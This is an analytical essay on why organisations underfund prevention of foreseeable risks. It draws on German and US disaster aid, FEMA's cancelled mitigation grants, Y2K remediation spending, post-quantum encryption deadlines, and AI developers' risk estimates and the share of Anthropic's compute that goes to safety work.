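Moral hazard arises only when people expect generous aid, and many don't. In July 2021 floods killed more than 180 people in Germany, and the government promised to cover up to 80% of the damage. In *Disaster Aid and Support for Mandatory Insurance*, Garbarino, Möhrle and colleagues (2024) report a survey, conducted four months after the floods, that asked about 8,000 Germans to imagine a similar flood in their own region. Some 47% expected no aid at all, and the average respondent expected the state to cover 18% of the damage. In the example, a town that expected 18% would still build its defences. German firms also generally expect little aid, according to a 2025 policy brief by the same team, *Disaster Aid, Insurance, and Fairness*.

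American households would be right to expect little federal disaster aid. FEMA gave just over $3 billion to 1.2 million households after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the 2025 Los Angeles fires and the 2025 Texas floods, according to HSToday's *GAO*, a summary of a government audit. That averages roughly $2,500 per household, which would not tempt an informed owner to leave a $300,000 house unprotected.

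Ignorance of the risk is a strong rival explanation. Landry and colleagues cite a survey in which 43% of US households wrongly believed that an ordinary home policy covered flooding. In their sample, only 28% both knew whether they lived in a high-risk flood zone and understood that a hurricane this year doesn't change the odds for next year. A study by Federal Reserve economists linked doubts about climate change to not buying flood insurance, but *Climate deniers shun flood insurance, Federal Reserve economists say* (Rahim, 2025) quotes an expert who said there were "a bazillion other reasons".

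Yet the Gulf Coast owners expected, on average, about seven major hurricanes to hit their community in 50 years, each doing damage worth about a third of their house's value. Multiplying those averages gives an expected loss of nearly 5% of that value every year. This estimate is rough, and it includes wind damage, which flood insurance doesn't cover. Still, only a third of the owners had flood insurance. Like Vanguard's clients, they seem to have acted only weakly on their stated beliefs.

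### Who can count on being rescued

Local governments have much more reason than households to expect help. Most US disaster relief goes to them and to the states, to clear debris and rebuild roads and public buildings. In 1955, federal relief covered about 6% of the damage from Hurricane Diane and its floods. According to Kousky and colleagues' Florida paper, it covered about 70% of the damage from the 2005 hurricane season and other disasters up to 2008, and 75% after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The town in the example would not build its defences if it expected either of the later rates.

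National governments may behave in the same way. The Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma* cites research by Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt on 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They found that countries that had received more foreign aid in the past took fewer protective measures. This isn't fully independent support, because Cato is a libertarian think tank that favours less federal disaster aid and Raschky also worked on the insurance studies. But unlike most of the household studies, the research concerns prevention itself.

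### The adaptation gap

The best-known measure of underfunding in climate adaptation is the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) estimate that developing countries will need more than $310 billion a year by 2035, 12 times what they receive in international public finance (UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre, *Slow climate adaptation threatening lives and economies*, 2025). *Adaptation finance gap* (Watkiss, Butera and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of UNEP's report, puts the need at $365 billion when it is based on countries' own plans instead of models. International public finance for adaptation fell from $28 billion in 2022 to $26 billion in 2023. Rich countries had promised about $40 billion by 2025 but were on course to miss that goal, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the gap in finance for climate adaptation*.

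The ratio of 12 compares the need in 2035 with the money transferred in 2023. It also leaves out private investment and developing countries' own spending, so it overstates the shortfall in total spending.

The expectation of rescue could partly explain why recipient countries leave some adaptation undone, but it can't explain why donors give so little. A donor government doesn't expect anyone to reimburse it for a flood in Bangladesh. Most of the flood's losses don't reach the donor's voters, so they are external to the donor.

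### The cancelled grants

Since a rescuer pays for much of the damage, it can save money by paying for prevention. In the example, the government's expected aid bill is $4 million, twice the price of the defences.

The US National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit that Congress established, estimated in 2019 that federal grants for disaster mitigation had saved $6 for every $1 spent. It put the saving at $4 for retrofitting private buildings and $11 for adopting modern building codes. These figures include avoided deaths, injuries, business interruption and repairs, regardless of who would have borne the losses, and discount future savings at only about 2% a year. They are also averages for selected projects. Only cost-effective projects qualify for FEMA's mitigation grants, according to GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, so the next billion dollars might save less than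 $6 for each $1.

*FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the programme as the largest competitive source of US funding for mitigation before disasters, with more than $4.6 billion on offer. FEMA ended BRIC on 4 April 2025 and cancelled pending applications. A group of states sued, and on 11 December a federal judge ruled the termination unlawful and ordered FEMA to restore the programme. The states had to return to court before FEMA complied. In March 2026 it offered up to $1 billion in new grants (Hirji and Rosenthal, 2026, *FEMA to Offer $1 Billion for Disaster Resilience After Lawsuit*), with applications open until 23 July (FEMA, 2026).

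The programme had also been slow before the cancellation. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), a sharply critical blog post, reports figures from a GAO audit. By March 2025 FEMA had awarded about $2.5 billion but paid out $62 million, and it had closed only 37 of 1,245 projects. Another 700 applications worth about $2.2 billion were waiting for a decision. A town waiting for a decision has a good reason not to spend its own money yet, so offering prevention grants can delay prevention.

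By September 2026 states were also unsure how much relief they would get after a disaster, according to *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026). If towns neglected prevention mainly because they expected rescue, this doubt should have pushed them to protect themselves. But *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) found communities scaling back long-planned projects. These communities had lost project funding as well as some confidence in relief, so the two effects are hard to separate. Studying towns that had never applied for a grant would be a better test. In November the federal government was still cutting or stalling prevention money, according to SEJ's *Disaster-Prone Communities Face Cuts and Slowdowns in Federal Help* (2026).

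### Why companies might not adapt

Companies have less reason than towns to count on rescue, although Germany's 2021 aid covered businesses. At least three other factors could explain low spending on adaptation.

A retrofit's benefits may arrive too late to meet the company's hurdle rate. If it saves the same amount every year for 75 years, and those savings are worth $4 per $1 spent at a 2.2% discount rate, they are worth only about $0.73 at 15%.

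Local forecasts may also be too uncertain to act on. A flood barrier that costs $200,000 a year and prevents a $10 million loss breaks even at a 2% yearly chance of flooding. If the chance is 1% under one climate model and 4% under another, the company can't tell whether to buy the barrier. It would learn much less by waiting than it would with a new kind of cyber attack, because a dry decade is only weak evidence that the risk is low. The company would do better to take cheap steps now, such as moving electrical equipment upstairs.

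A company might also plan to sell the asset before the damage comes. For example, a flood wall might cost $1 million and save $100,000 a year for 30 years. At a 6% discount rate the savings are worth $1.38 million, so an owner who stays should build it. An owner who sells after ten years collects savings worth only $736,000. If the buyer understands the flood risk and pays more for a protected building, the higher price covers the rest of the cost and the seller should still build. So selling early is a reason to skip the wall only if buyers can't see the risk or don't care about it.

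Corporate disclosures give buyers little useful information. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Goldstein and colleagues analysed more than 1,600 corporate adaptation strategies. They found that companies tended to underestimate the size of the risk, overlook effects beyond their own operations, such as those on suppliers and customers, and treat climate change as gradual when damage can increase suddenly. A company may also disclose a flood risk without having set aside money to deal with it, so counting disclosures is a poor way to measure adaptation.

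Data on individual sites could help separate these explanations. If companies underinvest because they expect rescue, protection should be weakest where past aid to businesses was most generous. If they underinvest because they plan to sell, protection should be weakest in buildings that change hands often, and should improve when sellers must disclose flood history. If high hurdle rates are the cause, companies should underfund all projects with slow returns, including those unrelated to climate.

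### Rescue with conditions

Governments can promise help in advance but attach conditions. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can refuse all flood relief or set different responses for different circumstances. A rule is useless if nobody expects the government to keep it, so conditions work best if they apply before the flood. In Kydland and Prescott's flood example, a law against building on the floodplain is enough.

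The US rule that aid recipients must insure themselves is such a condition, because it takes effect before the next flood. In Austria, by contrast, insured households receive less from the public disaster fund, which CCCA (2025), an Austrian climate research network, says makes people less likely to insure. Suppose a fund covers 30% of whatever insurance doesn't, and a flood does €50,000 of damage. An uninsured household gets €15,000. A household with €10,000 of insurance gets that plus 30% of the remaining €40,000, or €22,000 in total, so the €10,000 payout leaves it only €7,000 better off than the uninsured household. Basing the aid on total damage, with a cap so that nobody gains from a flood, would remove that penalty.

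With compulsory insurance, the state does not have to refuse aid to anyone. Garbarino and colleagues found that 39% of respondents supported compulsory insurance and 27% opposed it before they received any information about aid. Telling respondents how much aid the state had paid in 2021 raised support by about four percentage points, mainly because they came to see insurance as fairer than aid.

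Insurance encourages prevention only if the premium reflects the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is mainly about insuring advanced AI, notes that the US government charges essentially flat rates for backing terrorism insurance, and that there is evidence that insurers take less care as a result. The federal flood insurance programme has moved closer to pricing each property's risk. EDF's *Study Finds FEMA's New Flood Insurance Pricing Is Improving Risk Signals* (2025) describes a study in which the resulting premium increases substantially reduced the number of policies, especially in poorer communities. People who drop their insurance are the ones who will need rescuing after the next flood. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Federal Flood Insurance Carries Two Moral Hazards* therefore favours charging the full price to those who can afford it and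 helping everyone else with cheaper insurance, money to make their homes safer, or buyouts.

Insurers usually limit moral hazard with deductibles, which leave the first part of a loss with the victim. UGA CAES Field Report's *At-risk homeowners may forgo flood insurance* gives the example of a driver who parks more carefully because a theft would still cost them something. The town's deductible has to be large to have any effect. If aid covers 80% of damage above $2 million, the town's expected loss is $1.8 million, and it still doesn't build. Raising the deductible to $3 million increases the expected loss to $2.2 million, which is enough for the town to build.

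In 2016 FEMA proposed a disaster deductible that states could reduce by spending on mitigation, but it never adopted the plan. A town that can't afford defences would also struggle to pay a $3 million deductible, and after a flood the government would face the same pressure to waive it as it does to pay for the damage.

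## The Year 2000 problem, a risk that was paid for

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the clearest large example of a technology risk that organisations both expected and paid to prevent. Organisations that stored years as two digits had to repair their software before 1 January 2000, a date nobody could postpone, or cope with the failures afterwards. US organisations alone spent roughly $100 billion on the problem.

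### The fault and its repair

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers saved space by writing 1965 as 65. The programmers expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their machines and software, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. But many firms kept modifying old programs, so code from the 1970s was still running in the 1990s.

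A pension program might calculate someone's age by subtracting their two-digit year of birth from the two-digit current year. For a person born in 1935, this gives 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999, but 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000.

According to *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Commerce Department, a Y2K error was usually cheap to correct once found. Most of the money went on finding errors and testing corrections. Organisations began by listing their systems, and few already had such a list. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) quotes John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K effort, as saying that no federal agency had a complete inventory beforehand.

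Programmers then corrected the dates, either by storing all four digits of the year or by using a cheaper method called windowing, in which a program reads, for example, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Two systems with different cutoff years could misread each other's dates. Next, programmers set the clock forward and tested the system. Testing took up to half of the total cost, because a correction in one place often caused an error in another. Some experts found that 5% to 10% of repaired and extensively checked software was still defective, so organisations also made contingency plans, such as switching to manual work or keeping extra staff on duty.

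The railway company Union Pacific examined 7,000 programs containing 12 million lines of code and estimated that converting them would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people. A common rule of thumb was that conversion cost $1 a line, which for Union Pacific would be $12 million, or $60 for each hour of work.

Chips built into pumps, traffic lights and factory equipment were a separate worry, because owners often couldn't tell whether a chip used dates. Many businesses replaced the equipment, while about 10% chose to wait and fix whatever failed.

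### What it cost and when the work began

No two estimates counted the same things. Brown and Campbell estimated about $100 billion for the United States and thought the true figure was between $50 billion and $150 billion. Federal Reserve analysts, whose method they considered conservative, estimated $65 billion for 1998 to 2000. The research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) estimated $114 billion for 1995 to 2001, including $66 billion for 1998 to 2000, which is close to the Federal Reserve figure. Gartner's range for the United States was much higher, at $150 billion to $225 billion.

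Worldwide estimates are less reliable. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites $320 billion from IDC and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist. Some of the money paid for new systems that organisations would have bought a few years later anyway, so the extra cost of Y2K was lower than any of these totals.

Most of the US money came late, according to IDC's yearly estimates. In the table, "key systems" are those that 24 federal departments and agencies considered critical to their work.

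| Year | US spending | Share of the total spent by year's end | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $4.6 billion | 4% | A federal working group on Y2K first met |
| 1996 | $15.5 billion | 18% | Congress held its first hearing |
| 1997 | $27.3 billion | 42% | 21% of key federal systems were ready in May |
| 1998 | $31.9 billion | 70% | 40% of key systems were ready in May |
| 1999 | $28.9 billion | 95% | 99.9% of key systems were ready in December |
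| 2000–2001 | $5.8 billion | 100% | Organisations finished postponed repairs |

Many organisations had barely started work on the Year 2000 problem by 1998. OECD (1998) warned that governments and firms were still underestimating it and that full-scale work was only beginning in many countries. A review of US company filings, reported in Enterprise Systems Journal's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1998), found that only 27% of companies had finished assessing their systems and that 30% did not mention Y2K. The journal concluded that the 73% that had not finished their assessments had not begun correcting code.

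That is hard to reconcile with IDC's estimate that 42% of the money had been spent by the end of 1997. Both could be right if the heaviest computer users began early. But IDC based its estimate on surveys from early 1999, so its figures for the first years depend partly on what respondents remembered.

By 1999, more than 85% of the 1,145 North American organisations in one IDC survey expected to finish their Year 2000 work by the third quarter. In a July poll of US manufacturers, 80% said they had finished. These were firms' own reports, and Brown and Campbell cautioned that public scrutiny gave businesses a reason to sound more confident than they were.

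### What moved the money

The fixed date made neglect harder to get away with. If a risk has a 10% chance of causing an incident each year, a manager who ignores it for three years and then moves on has a 73% chance of leaving before anything happens. With Y2K, everyone knew when the failures would come and could work out who would be in charge. Anne Reed, chief information officer at the US Agriculture Department, told Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that managers understood they would answer for programmes that stopped.

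But programmers had known about the date for decades, and IDC attributed only 4% of the spending to 1995 and none to earlier years. A deadline five years away was evidently not enough by itself to prompt much spending. Several other pressures arose as the date approached.

In three US cases, authority over Y2K work went to one person or office that could see the total potential loss. In January 1998 GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, was severely behind, with no central programme, no complete inventory and no schedule. The FAA then set up a strong Y2K office to direct the work, and by September 1999 GAO was calling its progress excellent. For the government as a whole, President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion under Koskinen in February 1998. That August, the defense secretary ordered commanders to treat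 Y2K as a major threat to military readiness.

Koskinen told governors and company presidents that they didn't need to understand the technology, only to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" at every senior meeting, he recalled in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020). When company boards ask security chiefs much the same question, experts call it superficial. The question worked better for Y2K because it had a measurable answer, such as the percentage of critical systems that were ready.

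Securities regulation put similar pressure on companies. After Senator Robert Bennett introduced a bill on Y2K disclosure, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued its *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) to clarify what existing law required. The SEC expected the issue to be material for "the vast majority" of companies, according to FindLaw's *SEC Issues Formal Guidance on Year 2000 Disclosures*. The SEC's chairman wrote to executives at more than 9,000 listed companies, and the agency took action against securities brokers that failed to report their readiness.

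Companies were wary of sharing information because they feared that anything they said about a product or a test could end up in a lawsuit, and that sharing fixes with competitors could break antitrust law. In one survey that Brown and Campbell cite, 22% of firms thought they were better prepared than their lawyers let them say. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith. According to the final report of the President's Council, which GAO summarises, firms then shared much more. Several large telephone companies offered to help smaller ones, and leaders of the electricity industry held regional meetings to explain the faults they had found and how they had tested for them.

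The SEC's guidance and the Disclosure Act can't explain most of the spending. By IDC's estimate, organisations had spent $47 billion before 1998. Yearly spending rose by only 17% in 1998 and fell in 1999. They probably did more to speed up work at organisations that were behind, and to help them avoid repeating other firms' mistakes, than to raise total spending.

Customers and supervisors pressed some industries earlier. In February and April 1997 two senators wrote to the six federal agencies that supervise banks, asking how ready the agencies and their banks were. The replies worried the senators enough that they called a hearing. US banks spent more than $9 billion in all. By 1999 finance was among the best-prepared sectors, while health care and education were among the least prepared. Supervision may partly explain this difference, but banks also had more to lose because interest calculations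 depend on dates.

Telephone companies assessed the electricity companies they relied on, banks assessed the telephone companies, and all of them began publishing what they found. Multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and pushed their host countries to prepare. Auditors did much of the checking within government. The Defense Department's inspector general and the armed services' auditors issued more than 200 reports on Y2K progress.

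Finally, nobody promised to rescue the unprepared. Brown and Campbell found no evidence of moral hazard in the United States, where government programmes insisted that each organisation was responsible for its own repairs. China at first suggested that foreign suppliers should pay for failures in their equipment, but changed its position when officials saw how complex the problem was. Congress did give federal agencies $3.35 billion in emergency money, but to pay for repairs before the date change rather than losses after it. The Treasury Department said it couldn't have fixed some critical systems without this money. The emergency fund also meant that agencies didn't have to secure the money in an ordinary budget round.

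### Was the money wasted?

Very little went wrong in January 2000, even in places that had done little to prepare. Analysts generally agreed that the United States had spent more per person than Italy, Spain or Russia, yet none of these countries suffered serious disruption. Small businesses, which had also worried US officials, avoided widespread trouble. Karl (2000), in *When does the new millennium begin?*, reported that critics were asking within two days whether the price had been too high, and the Sydney Morning Herald asked for a refund.

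Countries with fewer computers had less to repair. The United States had about a quarter of the world's computer equipment, and its systems were more interconnected than most. A government that spent much less than the United States did could therefore have been just as well protected.

Countries that started late also paid less for the same protection. They could use diagnostic software and lessons that American firms had already paid for. The Senate Special Committee thought observers had underestimated how much repair took place in the last two months of 1999. Many countries set their computers' clocks back, which was a cheap way to postpone the fault. Others benefited from their suppliers' work. An airline that did nothing still flew aircraft that Boeing or Airbus had spent hundreds of millions of dollars checking, and a small firm using ordinary commercial software could benefit when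 the supplier corrected it.

Some failures went unreported. On the website of the UN-backed centre coordinating the international work, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Brazil, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described many. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, told colleagues that people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. Organisations also had staff standing by to fix problems before anyone noticed. Japan planned to have 100,000 technicians on call on New Year's Eve.

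Unreported failures don't fully justify the spending, though. A failure that an organisation could fix quietly in an afternoon did little damage, which suggests that it would have been reasonable to wait and fix it when it happened.

Failures in the United States show that the fault was real but could be mild. By mid-February 2000, 872 submitters had sent Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Most errors came from providers that hadn't upgraded their systems. Medicare's contractors returned the claims, and no major disruption followed. A warning system for dangerous winds failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in a storm. The ground station for a spy satellite system did not return to full operation until 3 January.

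The people who defended the spending had reasons to do so. Koskinen said he knew of no bank, power company or telephone company that thought it could have done as well with half the money (USINFO, 2000), but few executives would have volunteered that they had wasted millions. Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee on the problem, argued that company boards would never have allowed waste on that scale (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000). Brown and Campbell give two reasons to doubt Horn's argument. Where a few firms dominate an industry, they tend to copy one another's spending. A regulated monopoly can often pass the cost to its customers, so it has an incentive to fix everything, whether or not a fix is worth its price.

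The clearest sign of overspending is the failure rate of embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail, but testing in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. Owners who had replaced equipment because of the earlier estimate had mostly replaced things that would have worked. They couldn't have known that at the time, but a large test on a random sample of chips in 1997 might have shown it.

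Comparing countries can't show how much of the $100 billion was worth spending, because countries differed in their computers, suppliers and repairs. A better test would compare similar firms that ran the same software, only some of which had repaired it. Repairs also differed in value. A shop that would lose $2,000 of trade while it fixed its accounts program if it failed did better to wait than to pay a consultant $5,000 to check the program beforehand. A bank that risked corrupting every customer's balance had far more to lose, and it could see the failure happen in a test laboratory before deciding to pay.

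The programme as a whole didn't need to prevent much to be worthwhile. Its $100 billion cost was about 1% of US output in 1999. If doing nothing had carried a 20% chance of losing 5% of one year's output, the expected loss would have equalled that cost. That wouldn't show that the last $30 billion was well spent. Evidence from January 2000 can't show it either, because almost everyone who ran a critical system had repaired it.

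### Conditions that other risks lack

US federal agencies offer a rough comparison, because they also faced computer security risks, which had no fixed date. In September 2000, months after their success with Y2K, audits showed significant security weaknesses at 24 of the largest agencies. An official responsible for protecting critical systems named a lack of money as a key obstacle. Agencies may have neglected security partly because Y2K had taken up their time and budgets, but the comparison still suggests that their success with Y2K owed a good deal to the kind of problem it was.

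The White House budget office made that argument when it commented on a draft of GAO's report. It pointed out that Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline and had needed no long-term research, whereas security threats keep changing. GAO agreed that Y2K was unique but thought strong central leadership would still help elsewhere.

| Risk | Date | Owner | Who bears the loss | Testable repair | Disclosure |
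|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Fixed and known | Each organisation, often through one Y2K office | Mostly the organisation, partly its customers | Yes: set the clock forward and run the system | Listed US companies had to report their readiness |
| Cyber security | None, since attackers choose when to strike | Often a security chief, but many firms share the duty | The firm, its customers and its suppliers | Partly: a patch is testable, but attackers find new flaws | Serious incidents at listed US companies, with little about defences |
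| Pandemics | None | Many governments and WHO | Almost everyone | Partly: exercises and small outbreaks test the response | Countries largely assess themselves |
| Climate damage | None, since it builds up over decades | Property owners, towns and national governments | Owners, then taxpayers | Partly: engineers can test a flood wall but not the forecast | Patchy, and companies tend to understate the risk |
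| Advanced AI | None that experts agree on | Mainly the developer | In a severe case, mostly people outside the developer | Partly: tests can find faults but can't show that none remain | Depends on the company and the country |

Y2K had every advantage in the table, so this case alone can't show which mattered most. Being able to test the repairs was probably among the most important. It let the budget office track each agency's progress as a percentage, and it let executives who paid for the work see before January 2000 that it had succeeded. For the other risks, proof that prevention worked comes slowly or not at all, as with pandemic preparedness.

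Governments can't know when an earthquake or an attack will come, but they can set a deadline for preparing. Y2K provides evidence on how well that works, because the White House told agencies to finish by March 1999, months before the real deadline, which couldn't be moved. Only 13 of the 24 major agencies finished by March, but 99.9% of the agencies' key systems were ready by December. The earlier deadline may still have been useful, since an agency that aims for March and finishes in October has avoided disaster, while one that aims for December might not.

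### A deadline for new encryption

The move to quantum-resistant encryption is a current test of official deadlines. Banks, websites and governments rely on encryption that a large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to calculate, could break. In 2022 the White House set a goal of removing as much of this risk as feasible from federal systems by 2035, and Congress required agencies to keep inventories of vulnerable systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the first three replacement standards in August 2024.

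Replacing outdated encryption resembles Y2K repair. Organisations have to find every place where their software uses the old methods, replace them, test the result and press their suppliers to do the same. But nobody knows when a quantum computer able to break the old encryption will arrive. Systems that still use it also keep working normally after the deadline, so nobody sees a failure when a manager misses it.

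Losses can also begin before the deadline, because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as a rule. If information must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years and such a computer is *z* years away, the owner is already too late when *x* + *y* is greater than *z*. Medical records that a hospital sends with the old encryption in 2034 and must keep private for 20 years are safe only if no such computer exists before 2054. Finishing the replacement in 2035 is therefore late for records like these.

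The official goal does at least have a cost estimate. In 2024 the White House put the cost at about $7.1 billion for federal agencies between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $650 million a year. Federal Y2K spending was about $8.3 billion over some five years, or $1.7 billion a year, when prices were about half as high. The gap is smaller than it looks because the encryption estimate leaves out national security systems and the Y2K figure includes the armed forces. The estimate also provides no funding, so agencies still have to request the money and receive it well before the target date.

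If organisations followed the Y2K pattern with a deadline of the end of 2035, they would have spent only 4% of the total by the end of 2031 and 42% by the end of 2033. That would be just about soon enough to meet the deadline, but far too late to protect data that must stay secret for a long time. Intermediate deadlines could bring the spending forward. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to finish planning by 2028 and complete their most important upgrades by 2031, but the advice is not binding.

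Purchasing rules may do more than a distant deadline to get prevention funded. During Y2K, federal buyers generally had to choose products that already handled the year 2000 or could be made to. Similarly, the US National Security Agency set January 2027 as the date from which new equipment for national security systems should, with some exceptions, support quantum-resistant encryption. Such a rule moves part of the cost into existing equipment budgets, so a security chief doesn't have to win a new budget line. But it does little for old equipment that nobody plans to replace, which accounted for much of the Y2K work.

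Some older systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970 and will reach the largest number they can store on 19 January 2038, about two years after the encryption goal. Nobody can move that date, and systems that have not been repaired by then may visibly fail. If organisations repair their clocks on time but are still using the old encryption, the official deadline will have worked less well than one set by the technology itself.

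## What AI developers say about the risk and what they spend on safety

Nobody knows whether or when advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, but some of its developers have estimated the probability. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its public share sale. Most companies use the risk section of a prospectus to warn about competition, regulation and the economy, but Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

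Anthropic is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this status requires the company to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The social optimum is therefore a fairer benchmark for Anthropic than for a carmaker, though a duty to "balance" leaves directors plenty of discretion.

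### The odds that developers give

Leaders of rival companies have made similar statements, mostly without numbers. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% to 20%. Hassabis called the risk non-zero in 2025 but declined to give a figure, because it would imply a precision that nobody has.

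In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a way to deliberately slow automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared and more than 1,300 soon afterwards, according to *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Signing a letter takes less thought than estimating a probability, so the number of signatures is evidence of how widespread the worry is, but not of how strong it is.

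Amodei's range has some of the same problems as the Arkose Labs survey. He gave it in a 2023 interview as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. That could include disasters that most people survive, so "destroys humanity" may be a harsher summary than he intended. He also set no date, and his figure covers AI from every developer, including those he doesn't control. Above all, it doesn't show how far extra spending at Anthropic would lower the risk, so even a 25% risk could be consistent with spending a great deal or nothing.

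### Six per cent of research compute

In September 2026, days after Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of its three measurements was how Anthropic divided its compute, the computing capacity used to train, study and run AI models. Safety work accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

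Compute is sensible to count because outsiders can check a quantity of chips more easily than a claim about priorities. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) reports that Anthropic argued compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

Anthropic's 6% matches the 6% in the Arkose Labs survey by coincidence. Anthropic's figure is a share of its research compute, while the survey's is an average share of security budgets. The retail and hospitality companies in the benchmark spent 0.75% of revenue on security, so 6% of that would be about 0.05% of revenue. Anthropic's 6% works out at more than 2% of its revenue, roughly fifty times as much.

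The figure also depends on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both less likely to cause harm and a better product. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed a strict rule for public disclosures, under which any work that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. A company that counted every project with a safety purpose would report a higher safety share for the same work.

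They illustrated the rule with an invented developer. It uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research, 21% to serve customers and 4% to run classifiers, which are programs that check for misuse. The remaining 7% sits idle. Non-capability research therefore takes about 6% of all research compute (4 out of 68). If the developer also counted the classifiers as safety spending, safety's share of its total compute would double from 4% to 8%. Either way of counting is valid, since classifiers do prevent harm, but they protect against today's misuse and do little to make the next model safe.

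Auditors could check such a disclosure, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems to monitor these measurements. Dean and Larsen think an audit with enough precautions could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company were trying to mislead. If they mean six percentage points of all compute, that margin would exceed the 4% that the hypothetical developer uses for research unrelated to capability.

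### What it comes to in money

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives nearly the same figure and reports that the company spent $433 million in all of 2023.

Safety's part of that depends on how much went to research, for which Anthropic's accounts give only a bound. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculated from them that at least 62% of compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, was for something other than serving paying customers. Those shares of third-quarter compute spending come to $6.1 billion to $7.2 billion. Six per cent of that is $370 million to $430 million, so Anthropic's safety compute cost roughly $0.4 billion in the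 quarter, or $1.6 billion a year. The quarterly figure is about 2.4% of Anthropic's $17 billion revenue for the quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

This estimate could be wrong because it extrapolates from one week in July to three months. Even a steady safety programme takes a smaller share of compute in weeks when a large training run is under way. If safety always used 1 unit of compute while total research use varied between 10 and 25 units, safety's share would vary between 10% and 4%.

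The research figure is probably too high, because some of the compute that doesn't serve paying customers serves free users and Anthropic's own staff. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on answering users. By that estimate, research was 60% of the total, close to Gan's minimum for that year, but the true share for 2026 could be lower than 73%.

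Compute prices also vary, so a project's share of the spending can differ a good deal from its share of the chips. TMTPost reports that the $9.9 billion includes $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost far more than compute bought on multi-year contracts.

Compute figures leave out staff costs, which may matter more for safety than for capability research, since a person can spend months studying a model that took thousands of chips to train. Epoch AI put Anthropic's staff and other non-compute costs at $2.9 billion in 2025, out of total costs of $9.7 billion. If half of the $2.9 billion paid for researchers, a fifth of those researchers worked on safety, and safety also received 6% of research compute, then safety would have accounted for about $0.54 billion of a $5.55 billion research budget, or nearly 10%.

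If only half of the compute spending was research and safety's true share was 4%, the quarterly figure falls to $0.2 billion. If research took 73%, safety took 10% of that and safety staff cost another $0.2 billion, it rises to $0.9 billion. The amount is uncertain by a factor of about four, but even the higher figure is a small part of the company's spending.

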